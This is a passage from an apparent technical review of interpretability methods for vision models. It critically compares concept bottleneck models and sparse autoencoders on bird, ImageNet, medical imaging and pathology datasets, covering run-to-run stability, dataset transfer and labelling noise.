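For 200 birds, $k$ is 8, and the penalty for using 8,192 concepts divides DN-CBM's accuracy by 1.44, giving a score of 46.2. PS-CBM scores 53.3. The penalty is mild, but it is based on yes-or-no concepts, and these models use real-valued concepts, which can carry much more information.

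PS-CBM's lead is also weak evidence for its concepts. If its concept layer is linear, a linear classifier on the raw activations could make the same predictions, so the lead must come from differences in training. The concepts may also leak class information, because PS-CBM labels a concept as present only in images of the classes that list it. VLG-CBM does the same, which is why "bird pizza" could work as a concept there. Accuracy rose sharply when Zhao and colleagues allowed each class one concept of its own instead of none, as it would if those concepts acted as class detectors.

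The two papers also report different baselines. For a linear classifier on CUB with the CLIP ResNet-50 backbone, Zhao and colleagues report 67.4% and Gong and colleagues report 72.1%. PS-CBM's 70.1% is above the first figure but below the second. VLG-CBM scores higher than DN-CBM in one paper and lower in the other. Differences of two or three points on birds are therefore weak evidence that one method is better than another.

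Gong and colleagues observe that broad concepts such as colour or type of object are enough for ImageNet, while fine-grained classes need parts. Their examples partly support this. A notebook computer has "a QWERTY keyboard layout", and a Forster's tern has "orange legs and feet". But a Tibetan terrier gets "a dark brown creature with black and white stripes", and for lesions the phrases are so general that "mix of brown, black, gray colors" is the top concept for both a basal cell carcinoma and a mole. The 39 volunteers who rated the explanations found most of the concepts visually identifiable, but Gong and colleagues didn't show them any skin lesions.

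### One dictionary, six datasets

In *Beyond SAEs*, Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026) come closer to a controlled comparison. They trained SAEs on CLIP and DINOv2 activations for ImageNet, then used the same dictionaries to recognise objects, scenes, food, textures and facial emotions. For each class, they used 50 training images to find the five latents that best separate it from the rest, and fitted a small classifier to those five.

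The score is the area under the precision-recall curve. It is 1 if the classifier ranks every image of the class above all other images, and about equal to the fraction of images that belong to the class if the ranking is random. The results below are for dictionaries of 12,288 latents, with about 128 active at a time.

| Dataset | Classes | Random ranking | CLIP, TopK | CLIP, matching pursuit | DINOv2, TopK | DINOv2, matching pursuit |
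|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caltech-256 (objects) | 256 | 0.004 | 0.74 | 0.82 | 0.78 | 0.81 |
| DTD (textures) | 47 | 0.02 | 0.59 | 0.62 | 0.69 | 0.68 |
| Food-101 (dishes) | 101 | 0.01 | 0.51 | 0.56 | 0.48 | 0.50 |
| RAF-DB (emotions) | 7 | 0.14 | 0.52 | 0.48 | 0.40 | 0.38 |
| SUN397 (scenes) | 397 | 0.003 | 0.44 | 0.49 | 0.44 | 0.45 |
| ImageNet (objects) | 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.34 | 0.45 | 0.39 | 0.42 |

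The best and worst results both come from datasets of everyday objects. ImageNet scores lowest even though the SAEs were trained on it, presumably because it has four times as many classes as Caltech-256 and many of them, such as dog breeds, look alike. The number and similarity of classes can therefore matter more than the subject. Relative to chance, the result for emotions is the weakest, because a random ranking scores 0.14 on that task.

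Results also depend on the backbone. DINOv2 does better on textures, while CLIP does better on emotions, perhaps because it learned from captions, which often mention how people look or feel. A study with only one backbone could therefore mistake a weakness of that backbone for a property of the domain.

These scores show that a few latents contain information about a class, but not that anyone could name those latents. The six datasets also include no medical images.

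### Do two training runs find the same concepts?

If a second SAE, trained on the same activations, found different concepts, it would be hard to say which set the backbone uses. Choi and colleagues trained each SAE three times, changing both the starting values and the order of the data. They paired the latents of two runs one to one so that the directions matched as well as possible, and measured

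$$\frac{1}{m} \sum_{k=1}^{m} \cos\big(d_k,\, d'_{\pi(k)}\big),$$

where $d_k$ is a direction from the first run and $d'_{\pi(k)}$ its partner from the second. They also calculated the correlation between the activations of paired latents, which shows whether the two respond to the same inputs. Averaged over nine combinations of dictionary size and sparsity, the correlations were:

| Method | CLIP | DINOv2 |
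|---|---|---|
| L1 | 0.53 | 0.61 |
| TopK | 0.63 | 0.69 |
| BatchTopK | 0.52 | 0.61 |
| Matryoshka | 0.31 | 0.47 |
| Matching pursuit | 0.45 | 0.49 |
| iSAE | 0.40 | 0.44 |
| ConSDL | 0.73 | 0.78 |

iSAE is a recent variant of TopK designed for consistency. ConSDL is Choi and colleagues' own method, which has no encoder. For each activation, it searches for the latents that best rebuild it under an L1 penalty, then refits their strengths without the penalty to undo the shrinkage. When it updates the dictionary, it penalises similar directions that are active together. Training the largest CLIP dictionary this way takes about ten times as long as training a TopK SAE.

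The two measures of agreement can differ. In the largest CLIP dictionaries, paired directions from matching pursuit had an average similarity of 0.69, but their activations had a correlation of only 0.28. The similarity between the paired latents' average activations on each image was 0.65, so they responded to broadly similar images and probably differed mainly in how strongly they responded to individual patches. For the Matryoshka SAE, the similarity of paired directions was only 0.27, while pairing up random directions of the same length would give roughly 0.15.

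Similarity across runs also varies widely between latents, which averages don't show. About 9,000 of ConSDL's 12,288 latents had a similarity above 0.7, compared with about 4,000 for the L1 SAE. Many of the additional latents are more specific. For example, the L1 SAE had one latent for beer bottles, while ConSDL had separate ones for bottle necks, bubbles and beer in glasses.

Duplicate latents can inflate agreement. Without the penalty on similar directions, ConSDL's score on CLIP was 0.85 instead of 0.78, but 5,564 latents were near-copies of others. When Choi and colleagues removed the copies, the score fell to 0.78. Brzozowski and Chung describe another source of inflation, which is that if activations lie far from the origin, all directions near them point roughly the same way. The cluster centres of DINOv2 activations had an average pairwise cosine similarity of 0.30, and subtracting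 the mean reduced this to zero.

Agreement between runs suggests that a dictionary is right but doesn't prove it. On artificial activations with known features, Choi and colleagues found a correlation of 0.90 between how well the directions agreed across runs and how well they matched the true ones. But those activations were built as sparse sums of directions, and real activations may not have that structure. Reproducible latents are also not always the most informative. On DINOv2, ConSDL's average score with five latents was 0.50, compared with 0.51 for the much less consistent Matryoshka SAE.

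Work on language models suggests that agreement between SAE runs depends heavily on the settings. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that about 64% of latents were stable across runs when 64 were active at a time, 56% when 128 were, and almost none when 256 were. Statistics from a single run predicted fairly well which latents would be stable, so researchers may not always need to train several SAEs. *Aligned Training* (2026) attributes part of the instability to the encoder and decoder being able to diverge, and reports that tying them more closely improves agreement.

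Agreement also separates trained networks from untrained ones, which several other scores do not. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026), a large share of latents recurred for the language model GPT-2, but few did for a copy with random weights. Latents that did not recur could still receive plausible descriptions, so a plausible description does not guarantee that the concept would appear again in a second run.

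None of these studies measured agreement for dictionaries trained on birds or skin lesions. De Santis and colleagues kept the concepts and labels fixed when they repeated M-CBM's training, so we don't know how many of the 73 skin concepts a second autoencoder would find. Concepts for rare lesions are probably the least likely to reappear, because those lesions have the fewest training images.

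## Concepts learned on one dataset and used on another

Post-hoc CBMs often learn their concepts from different images than the ones they classify. For example, a bird classifier might use a "striped" concept learned from photographs of fabrics. This can fail if the backbone represents stripes on birds differently from stripes on fabrics.

Suppose the activation has two entries. Striped fabrics average (4, 1) and plain ones (0, 1), so the concept layer learns to use only the first entry, with a cut-off of 2. If striped sparrows average (1.5, 1) and plain ones (0.5, 1), the first entry still ranks the birds correctly, but every bird falls below the cut-off and is classified as plain. A few labelled birds would be enough to correct the cut-off. If striped sparrows instead average (1, 3) and plain ones (1, 1), changing the cut-off will not help, because the stripes affect only the second entry,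 which the layer does not use.

### One network, two explanations

In 2022, Ramaswamy and colleagues explained the same scene classifier twice, once using concept labels from ADE20k (19,733 images) and once using labels from Pascal (10,103 images). They fitted a regression that predicts the classifier's output from the labelled concepts in each picture. The most important concepts for a hockey arena were "grandstand", "goal", "ice rink" and "scoreboard" with ADE20k, but "plaything" and "road" with Pascal. The explanation for a cornfield included "field" and "plant" with ADE20k, and "tire" and "dog" with Pascal.

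Naming individual units with Network Dissection gave similar results. Of 123 units, 60 received very different names from the two datasets, such as "pool table" from ADE20k and "horse" from Pascal. Polysemanticity does not seem to explain most of these differences, because a unit's overlap with the concept named using the other dataset was usually below the method's threshold of 0.04.

Finally, they learned TCAV directions for the same 32 concepts from each dataset. The two directions for a concept had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.08, although each recognised the concept reasonably well. This is weaker evidence than the names, because very different directions can give similar results. In a later experiment by Schmalwasser and colleagues, a concept layer's directions had an average similarity of 0.02 to the reference directions, yet the layer classified 98% of the concepts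 correctly.

Ramaswamy and colleagues suspect that the explanations differ because the datasets contain different things. For instance, dogs appear in 12.0% of the Pascal images but 0.5% of the ADE20k images. They recommend choosing concept images that resemble the classifier's training data.

They also found that concepts were often harder to learn than the classes they were supposed to explain. One explanation of "bathroom" used "toilet", "shower", "countertop", "bathtub" and "screen door", all of which were harder to recognise than a bathroom. This suggests that the classifier may not recognise bathrooms by first recognising these objects. But the comparison favours the classes, because the scene classifier was trained to recognise them, while the concepts were learned using only a linear classifier on top of a network trained on ImageNet.

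Later work quantifies how much a name can depend on chance. Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025), in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, consider $n$ images drawn at random from one source and a list of $M$ candidate names. They measure how often a unit or SAE latent is on when the named concept is present and off when it is absent. With probability $1-\delta$, this measured accuracy is within

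$$\sqrt{\frac{\log(2M/\delta)}{2n}}$$

of the true accuracy for every name on the list. With 10,000 images, 1,000 names and $\delta = 0.05$, the margin is 2.3 percentage points. Rare concepts are much harder to verify. If the score is instead how often the unit ranks an image with the concept above one without it, the margin for a concept found in one image in 1,000 is 73 points, which makes the guarantee useless.

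Yan and colleagues also resample the images many times to give each unit a set of possible names, which contains the right one with a guaranteed probability. Both guarantees assume that all images come from the same source. Resampling Pascal can therefore show whether a unit was named "horse" only because of the particular images sampled, but it can't show that the same unit would be named "pool table" on ADE20k.

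### A bound on the error

Schmalwasser and colleagues use a result from learning theory to limit how much worse a concept layer can do on a new dataset. They assume a covariate shift, meaning that the pictures differ between the datasets but any given picture would get the same concept label in both. The bound is

$$\text{error}_{\text{task}} \;\le\; \text{error}_{\text{source}} + \tfrac{1}{2}\hat{d} + \Omega + \lambda_{\text{ideal}},$$

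where the source is the dataset that supplied the concept and the task is the dataset where the model uses it. The term $\hat{d}$ measures how different the two datasets are. $\Omega$ allows for the limited number of pictures, and $\lambda_{\text{ideal}}$ is the combined error on both datasets of the best single concept layer.

To estimate $\hat{d}$, they train a linear classifier to tell from an activation which dataset the picture came from. If it is wrong for a fraction $\epsilon$ of the pictures, then

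$$\hat{d} \approx 2(1 - 2\epsilon).$$

Suppose a "striped" layer is wrong for 2% of the fabrics. If the dataset classifier is wrong 45% of the time, which is close to guessing, $\tfrac{1}{2}\hat{d}$ is 0.10 and the bound on the error for birds is 12%, plus the other two terms. If the dataset classifier is wrong 10% of the time, the bound is at least 82%, which is higher than the 50% error rate of random guessing.

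The bound is therefore informative only when the datasets are hard to tell apart, and fabrics and birds are easy to tell apart. A large $\hat{d}$ also doesn't prove that the concept will fail, because the dataset classifier can use any difference between the pictures, including differences in background that have nothing to do with stripes.

Schmalwasser and colleagues treat $\lambda_{\text{ideal}}$ as negligible, arguing that a concept with the same meaning in both datasets has a single best rule. However, a linear concept layer may not be able to represent that rule. If the backbone represents stripes on fabrics and stripes on birds in conflicting ways, no single direction will work well for both, even though people call both "stripes".

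In practice, $\hat{d}$ may be more useful for comparing possible sources of concept images, since estimating it requires no concept labels for the task. Schmalwasser and colleagues tested this on Elements, the synthetic dataset of coloured and textured shapes, using each of four sets of pictures as both source and task. The correlation between $\hat{d}$ and the actual change in error was above 0.9. Some pairs matched a set with itself, which makes a high correlation easier to obtain because both values should be close to zero.

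Repeating the test with CUB and Broden, the collection of labelled images behind Network Dissection, gave a correlation above 0.85. This result is harder to interpret because there were only two datasets and their concepts matched only loosely, with CUB's "upperparts" paired with Broden's "body". Also, when the source and task datasets differed, the examples with a concept came from the source and the examples without it came from the task. The concept layer could then succeed in training by learning to tell the datasets apart, which would by itself make its later errors correlate with $\hat{d}$.

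### How a trained classifier covers up the failure

On Elements, every picture in the task shows a single object, such as a red striped square, and the class depends on its shape, colour and texture. The backbone was trained on pictures with several objects. Schmalwasser and colleagues kept the backbone frozen and learned the concepts from four kinds of picture:

- pictures from the task itself
- pictures of several objects that all have the concept
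- pictures of several objects, at least one of which has the concept
- visually very different pictures, such as abstract striped patterns

They then put two classifiers on top of the concept scores. The first was an ordinary final layer trained on those scores. The second applied a fixed, correct rule for mapping concepts to classes, so it could succeed only if each score measured the concept it was named after.

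| Source of the concepts | Concepts correct on the source | Concepts correct on the task | Trained classifier | Fixed classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task pictures | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Several objects, all with the concept | 100% | 70% | 100% | 99% |
| Several objects, at least one with it | 82% | 89% | 100% | 85% |
| Very different pictures | 98% | 77% | 100% | 21% |

When the concepts were learned from very different pictures, the trained classifier was 100% accurate and the fixed one was 21% accurate, compared with about 3% for guessing among the 36 classes. The trained classifier can work even if the "striped" score doesn't track stripes because, as with random projections, it can learn whatever combination of scores separates the classes.

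High concept accuracy on the source dataset doesn't mean the concepts will work well on the task, since it was 98% for the very different pictures. Higher concept accuracy on the task doesn't always mean better classification either. The fixed classifier did far better with concepts from pictures where all the objects shared the concept than with concepts from very different pictures, even though the first set was less accurate on the task (70% versus 77%).

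The likely explanation is that some directions were roughly right but had the wrong cut-off, while others were wrong themselves. The directions learned from pictures where all the objects shared the concept had an average similarity of 0.97 to the reference directions, so their scores probably ranked the pictures correctly but fell on the wrong side of the cut-off. For the very different pictures, the average similarity was only 0.47. Anyone with a few concept labels for the task should therefore check how well the scores rank the pictures, as well as how many yes-or-no answers are right.

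Elements is an unusually clean test because its concepts are unambiguous and the rule for each class is known. Bird species have no equally reliable rules, so the fixed classifier is hard to reproduce on CUB. The 21% also comes from an extreme change in the images, and a smaller change could have a much smaller effect.

### Labelling errors that average out and errors that don't

Label-free CBMs and VLG-CBMs avoid this shift by training the concept layer on the task's own images. But their labels come from another model, which makes mistakes. Schmalwasser and colleagues show that the effect of these mistakes depends on whether they are related to the activations.

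Let $c_k(x)$ be the true label of concept $k$ for picture $x$, $\tilde{c}_k(x)$ the label from the other model, and $a_j(x)$ one entry of the activation. For a linear concept layer with a standard loss, training on the imperfect labels gives the same solution as training on the true ones if

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\tilde{c}_k(x) - c_k(x))\, a_j(x)\big] = 0$$

for every concept and every entry. In other words, the labelling errors must average to zero when weighted by each entry of the activation.

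Suppose a vision-language model labels a picture "boat" whenever it detects water. Its errors then occur on pictures where the entries for water are high, so they don't average out to zero. The concept layer learns to treat water as evidence of a boat, and adding more pictures labelled the same way won't correct it.

Random labelling mistakes do much less harm, though they don't meet the condition exactly. If a quarter of all labels are flipped at random, the average label is 0.75 for pictures with a boat and 0.25 for pictures without one. The errors still depend on whether there is a boat, so the trained scores move towards 0.5, but with enough pictures they stay on the correct side of it.

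On Elements, Schmalwasser and colleagues compared random flips with labels from CLIP, from DINOv3 (a successor to DINOv2, used here with text) and from the object detector Grounding DINO:

| Source of the labels | Concepts correct on the task | Trained classifier | Fixed classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| True labels, 25% flipped at random | 98% | 100% | 98% |
| CLIP | 56% | 99% | 54% |
| DINOv3 | 58% | 100% | 78% |
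| Grounding DINO | 85% | 100% | 4% |

With randomly flipped labels, the concept layer matched only 75% of its noisy training labels but 98% of the true ones, so it had largely averaged out the noise. With labels from the three models, the fixed classifier did much worse, but the trained one was again almost perfect.

Grounding DINO has the highest concept accuracy of the three models and by far the worst result with the fixed classifier. It often failed to detect concepts that were present. Each object has only one shape, one colour and one texture, so a concept layer that rarely detects any concept is right about most of them but can't identify the class. Grounding DINO was trained on natural photographs, while these images show geometric shapes on a white background. The 4% result is therefore poor evidence about how well VLG-CBM learns concepts such as beaks or steering wheels.

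Schmalwasser and colleagues suggest ranking labelling models by how strongly their errors correlate with the activations. On Elements, the average correlation was 0.142 for Grounding DINO, 0.152 for CLIP and 0.155 for DINOv3. This would make Grounding DINO the preferred labeller, although the fixed classifier did worst with its labels. A useful ranking would also need to consider at least the number and type of errors.

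For 50 of the CUB concepts, the errors of all three models correlated with the activations, while random flips of 40% of the labels did not. But errors were judged against CUB's own labels, so a correct answer from CLIP counts as an error wherever the CUB label is wrong. The direction of the result is still plausible, because a model trained on photographs and captions will tend to confuse things that often appear together.

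### Moving a sparse autoencoder between ImageNet and Open Images

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) needs no concept labels, so researchers can train one directly on images from the task. But reusing an existing SAE saves work, and a small dataset may not have enough images to train a large dictionary. Jacquier and colleagues tested reuse by training SAEs with 8,192 latents on ImageNet and on Open Images, a varied collection of everyday photographs, then testing each SAE on both datasets.

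The table shows their ordinary TopK SAEs with 64 active latents. "Own" means the SAE was trained on the same dataset as the test images, and "other" means it was trained on the other dataset. Coherence is the average Monosemanticity Score, which measures the similarity among the images that activate a latent.

| Test pictures | Backbone | Variance explained, own | Variance explained, other | Coherence, own | Coherence, other |
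|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open Images | CLIP | 0.758 | 0.759 | 0.386 | 0.427 |
| Open Images | SigLIP2 | 0.752 | 0.742 | 0.519 | 0.552 |
| Open Images | ViT | 0.704 | 0.686 | 0.129 | 0.169 |
| ImageNet | CLIP | 0.824 | 0.735 | 0.464 | 0.410 |
| ImageNet | SigLIP2 | 0.827 | 0.705 | 0.576 | 0.525 |
| ImageNet | ViT | 0.808 | 0.708 | 0.239 | 0.128 |

The SAEs trained on ImageNet transferred well to Open Images, where they reconstructed activations about as accurately as the SAEs trained on Open Images and had more coherent latents. The Open Images SAEs did clearly worse on ImageNet than the SAEs trained on ImageNet.

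One possible reason is the amount of training data. The ImageNet SAEs were trained on about 1.28 million images and the Open Images SAEs on about 507,000. Every SAE went through its training set 50 times, so the ImageNet SAEs had about two and a half times as much training. Training both on equal numbers of images would show whether ImageNet's images are also better for training.

Nearly all the latents still activated on the other dataset. The two sparsity penalties that Jacquier and colleagues introduced kept most of their benefit. With CLIP and 64 active latents, for example, the off-support penalty raised the coherence of the ImageNet SAE on Open Images from 0.427 to 0.460. They claim only that the penalties keep the latents more coherent on the other dataset, not that they make an SAE transfer better.

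These scores can't show whether a latent represents the same concept in both datasets. Suppose a latent responds to zebras in ImageNet and to striped shirts in Open Images. The latent could help reconstruct the activations in both datasets, and the images that activate it would look alike within each one. But the name "zebra", chosen from ImageNet pictures, would be wrong for Open Images.

### Sketches, paintings and difficult photographs

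A different test of transfer is whether the latents still contain enough information to identify the class when the style of the pictures changes. *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* (2025) reports such tests for three backbones. For each one, the researchers trained a linear classifier on the raw ImageNet activations and another on the SAE's latents. They then tested both on new pictures of ImageNet classes:

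| Test pictures | DINOv2, raw | DINOv2, SAE | CLIP, raw | CLIP, SAE | ResNet, raw | ResNet, SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet validation | 83.2% | 83.8% | 79.7% | 81.9% | 80.1% | 78.3% |
| New photographs | 75.0% | 75.5% | 70.2% | 72.5% | 68.6% | 66.4% |
| Pencil sketches | 62.2% | 63.4% | 53.5% | 53.8% | 28.8% | 25.4% |
| Difficult photographs | 58.2% | 61.8% | 42.1% | 39.6% | 5.0% | 2.6% |
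| Artistic renditions | 75.2% | 66.3% | 57.5% | 55.8% | 27.3% | 23.2% |

The paper concludes that SAE features improve generalisation to new kinds of picture. The table only partly supports this, because the SAE helped in five of the twelve comparisons outside the validation set. With DINOv2, the SAE improved accuracy on sketches by 1.2 percentage points but reduced accuracy on paintings, cartoons and other artistic renditions by 8.8. With ResNet, it reduced accuracy on every set. The researchers suggest this is because ResNet had been trained only on ImageNet, so its activations were less general to begin with. They also say more careful tuning might have improved the classifiers on the raw activations.

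As with other accuracy scores, a high score here wouldn't show that the concepts had kept their meaning. Results also differ between sketches and artistic renditions, so a model that succeeds on one unfamiliar style may not succeed on another.

### Choosing bird photographs with an ImageNet dictionary

Zhang, Hulkund and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Tail*, used SAE latents to decide which pictures to keep when there is room for only part of a training set. Let $x_{ik}$ be the activation of latent $k$ on picture $i$. In its simplest form, the method picks the set of pictures $S$ that maximises

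$$\sum_k \log\Big(1 + \sum_{i \in S} x_{ik}\Big).$$

Because of the logarithm, a picture with a rare concept adds more than another picture with a common one. The full method also favours pictures whose rare concepts recur in similar pictures, to avoid filling the set with outliers.

Zhang and colleagues tested whether each dataset needs its own SAE by comparing one trained on ImageNet with SAEs trained on two bird datasets, NABirds and Waterbirds. NABirds is a fine-grained dataset of bird species. Waterbirds shows landbirds and waterbirds against land or water backgrounds, and its score is the classifier's lowest accuracy on any combination of bird and background.

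| Pictures kept | NABirds, own SAE | NABirds, ImageNet SAE | Waterbirds, own SAE | Waterbirds, ImageNet SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 43.0% | 42.9% | 63.4% | 68.6% |
| 30% | 67.4% | 67.4% | 73.2% | 77.9% |
| 50% | 74.4% | 75.2% | 78.7% | 79.3% |

For this purpose, the ImageNet SAE did about as well as the SAEs trained on birds, or better. Its five-point lead on Waterbirds could easily be due to the settings, because the result at 10% ranged from 62.8% to 71.5% depending on how many similar pictures the method considered.

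Using the SAE improved accuracy on NABirds. At 10%, the full method reached 42.9%, compared with 34.9% when it used raw DINOv3 activations and 35.6% for pictures chosen at random. But the choice of backbone for the SAE made little difference. Averaged over the three set sizes, accuracy stayed between 60.8% and 62.0% for SAEs on five backbones. The task may therefore need only a reasonably varied dictionary, so similar results don't show that the ImageNet and bird SAEs found the same concepts.

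One example suggests that a recognisable concept carried over. A latent from the ImageNet SAE responded to human hands in 160 of the 23,929 NABirds training pictures. A random tenth of the data contained 20 of these pictures, while the method's selection contained 60. On test pictures that strongly activated the latent, accuracy rose from 28.6% to 51.4%. A hand looks much the same in a bird photograph as elsewhere, so the concept is easy to transfer. ImageNet also contains many birds, so its SAE was trained on images fairly similar to those in both datasets.

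None of these SAE experiments measured whether a name chosen on one dataset was still accurate on another. DN-CBM comes closer, since it reuses one set of names on several datasets. Researchers could test this more directly by naming each latent from ImageNet images, then checking the name against part or attribute labels in CUB. The names would probably be much less reliable for skin lesions, since ImageNet has few images of anything like a blue-white veil. Some researchers have trained SAEs on medical images instead.

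## Case studies in medicine and the natural sciences

Radiologists had already graded the concepts in the knee X-rays that Koh and colleagues used to build their concept bottleneck model. A sparse autoencoder's latents are named only after training, and the names are harder to check when the images take expertise to interpret. Almost anyone can recognise a latent for beaks, but few people could tell whether a latent responds to a type of immune cell or to the dye that a laboratory used. The strength of the evidence from these studies therefore depends largely on who or what checks the names.

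### Organs in CT and MRI scans

In *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning*, Wesp, Holland and colleagues (2026) trained Matryoshka SAEs on 909,873 images from 1,844 CT and MRI scans. They used BiomedParse, a backbone trained on biomedical images, and DINOv3, a general-purpose one.

They report that ten latents recover 87.8% of BiomedParse's performance at recognising anatomy. Performance here is how often a classifier ranks an image that shows a structure above one that doesn't. The full activations scored 0.907 and the ten latents about 0.80. But guessing scores 0.5, which would already count as 55% on this scale. Measured from chance upwards, the ten latents keep

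$$\frac{0.796 - 0.5}{0.907 - 0.5} \approx 73\%$$

of the performance. For DINOv3, the reported 82.4% becomes 61%.

Wesp and colleagues also searched for similar images by reducing each image to a "fingerprint" of its five strongest latents and retrieving the images with the most similar fingerprints. With BiomedParse, the retrieved images had an average similarity of 0.954 to the original, compared with 0.976 for a search with full activations. Their figure of 97.7% is the ratio of the two. A fingerprint of one latent already reached 0.93, so BiomedParse's activations may be so alike that even a crude search scores well. DINOv3 is the harder test, and with it five latents reached 0.831, compared with 0.895 for full activations.

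For both DINOv3 and BiomedParse, a medical vision-language model called MedGemma described the 100 latents whose top images agreed best on which organs they showed. Its input was the images and data such as the body region and the patient's age group, and no clinician took part. A second run of MedGemma was given the same images and picked the right description out of five for 83 of DINOv3's latents and 70 of BiomedParse's, where guessing would give 20. This is an easy test, because the wrong descriptions belonged to other latents and may have mentioned a different organ or type of scan. If the first run misread an image, the second is also likely to have misread it in the same way. The scans show only normal anatomy, so the study did not test whether SAEs find signs of disease.

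The study has a good control, an SAE trained on a copy of BiomedParse with random weights. This SAE explained up to 91.5% of the variance, but classifiers that used its latents scored only 0.61 to 0.65. Coherence scores distinguished the two models less clearly, ranging from 0.04 to 0.20 for the random copy, depending on the settings, and from 0.04 to 0.39 for the real BiomedParse.

### Chest X-rays and their reports

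According to Wesp and colleagues, the earlier study *An X-Ray Is Worth 15 Features* (Abdulaal et al., 2024) showed that a few SAE latents can represent clinically relevant findings in chest X-rays and help a system write radiology reports. That study used text paired with the images to help label its concepts.

Tang, Zhong and colleagues also use reports in *CXR-LanIC* (2025), but in a way that weakens the result. Using 205,845 training images from one hospital, they first trained a classifier for findings such as an enlarged heart or fluid around the lungs, which reached an average accuracy of 88%. They then trained 100 transcoders, which resemble sparse autoencoders but predict activations elsewhere in the network instead of rebuilding their own input. They kept about 5,000 of the 1.5 million latents, and a linear classifier bases each diagnosis on 20 to 50 of these.

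The transcoders take both the X-ray and the radiologist's report as input, and software extracted the diagnostic labels from those same reports. A latent could therefore respond only to the words "pleural effusion" in the report, and its top images would still all show fluid around the lungs. Because the classifier needs the finished report, it is also of little use to a radiologist who has not written one yet.

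Tang and colleagues describe the 5,000 patterns as visual and monosemantic, but they were still only planning to have a language model name the patterns and radiologists judge the explanations. A simple first check would be to remove the reports and see which latents still respond.

### Pathologists as judges

Pathologists diagnose diseases from thin, stained slices of tissue. A digital slide is too large for a network to process at once, so researchers cut it into patches and compute an activation for each.

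In *Histoscope*, software rated latents from a TopK SAE for colorectal tissue by how closely each kept to one diagnostic class. Two pathologists, who did not see these ratings, judged 82% of the sets of example patches to be monosemantic. They confirmed all 50 latents that the software had rated monosemantic, but they also found 32 of the 38 it had rated polysemantic to be monosemantic. Most of those 32 showed a single tissue pattern that occurs in several diagnoses, so an automatic score based on class labels would have wrongly rejected them.

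In *Dissecting and directing pathology foundation models*, Kim, Kaczmarzyk and colleagues (2026) trained PICASSO, a TopK SAE with 40,960 latents, on patches from more than 11,000 slides of 32 cancer types. Its backbone, Virchow2, was trained on tissue images. Two pathologists first named latents from the patches that activated them most. They then looked at how a patch changed when an image generator redrew it with one latent increasingly strengthened. When the latent was one they had named "lymphocyte", more of these immune cells appeared.

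The redrawn patches helped distinguish latents whose top patches looked alike. But the generator learned from the same slides as the SAE, so it may also generate features that usually appear alongside a concept. Kim, Kaczmarzyk and colleagues report that the pathologists found the concepts recognisable and clinically meaningful. The ratings in *Histoscope* are stronger evidence because they were blinded and included the failures.

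### Checking concepts against genes

Laboratories can now record where individual genes are active in the same slice of tissue that a pathologist examines. Some genes mark particular cell types, so researchers can use these measurements to test a latent without relying on anyone's opinion of the image. Vilars, Trinh and colleagues (2026) did this for 52 cell types in 27 tissue sections from 13 organs in *A Gene Informed Benchmark for BioScoring of Pathology Foundation Models*.

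They trained a BatchTopK SAE on each backbone without any gene data and sorted its latents into 3,000 groups. For each type of cell $s$, they then looked for the group $g$ with the highest

$$Q(g, s) = \rho(g, s) - 3\,U(g, s),$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between the group's activation and the activity of the marker genes across the tissue. $U$ is a penalty for groups that follow other types of cell more closely than they should.

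Suppose a group has a correlation of 0.6 with plasma cells, and plasma cells have a correlation of 0.5 with B cells because the two often lie close together. A group that responded only to plasma cells would still have a correlation of about $0.6 \times 0.5 = 0.30$ with B cells. If its actual correlation with B cells is 0.35, the excess is 0.05. With no other cell types to consider, $Q$ is $0.6 - 3 \times 0.05 = 0.45$.

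The eight pathology backbones had average scores of 0.30 to 0.37, and the three general-purpose ones 0.21 to 0.23. The gap varied widely by cell type. For the hormone-producing cells of the pancreas, the average correlation was 0.57 for pathology backbones and 0.09 for general ones. Both kinds of backbone did well on fat cells and ovarian cancer cells but failed on mast cells, a scattered type of immune cell, where the pathology backbones had correlations of at most 0.04.

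Wesp and colleagues found the opposite in CT and MRI scans, where the general-purpose DINOv3 had more coherent latents than BiomedParse. They suggest that a rich representation matters more than training on medical images. That may hold for organs, which are large and look quite different from one another, but evidently not for many types of cell. Vilars and colleagues also cite *Evaluating the Utility of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting a Pathology Foundation Model* (2025) for latents in a pathology model that track cell counts and have no counterpart in a natural-image model.

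Even the best groups correlated only weakly with the cells. Across the 27 cell types that occurred in at least two sections, their average correlation was between 0.21 and 0.37, depending on the backbone, while a linear model trained on the gene data reached 0.33 to 0.54. This comparison favours the SAE, because Vilars and colleagues chose each group using the same sections they scored it on, whereas they tested the linear model on sections left out of its training.

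The gene test also covers only what the laboratory measured. Of the 52 cell types, 31 belong to the immune system, and ordinary liver cells are missing because no section had measurements for their main marker genes. A latent that matches none of the 52 could therefore still represent a real cell type.

### Scanners and folded tissue

Slides from different laboratories can look different because tissue thickness, staining and scanners vary. If one hospital treats sicker patients, a classifier can learn to treat the colours from that hospital's scanner as a sign of severe disease. An SAE trained on such slides may then contain latents that represent the equipment.

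Witte, Lennartz and colleagues (2026), in *EXPOSE*, tried to find and remove these latents in a model that predicts whether prostate cancer will return within five years. They had images of 8,141 tissue samples from each of two scanners, matched in pairs. A consistent difference within the pairs must come from the imaging and not from the patients. The method has four steps:

1. Train an SAE with an L1 penalty on images from both scanners.
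2. Train a linear classifier to tell from the latents which scanner made an image.
3. Set the latents that point most strongly to the second scanner to zero.
4. Train another linear classifier on the remaining latents to predict relapse, using images from the first scanner only.

The table shows how often the model ranked a patient who relapsed above one who did not. The last column averages the results on four sets of images that differ in how the laboratory prepared or scanned the tissue. The researchers did not use any of these four sets for training.

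| Input to the relapse classifier | The two scanners | Other preparations |
|---|---|---|
| Original activations | 68.4% | 61.4% |
| All 3,840 latents | 69.3% | 60.9% |
| 256 latents removed | 69.6% | 61.0% |
| 3,500 latents removed | 69.2% | 62.2% |

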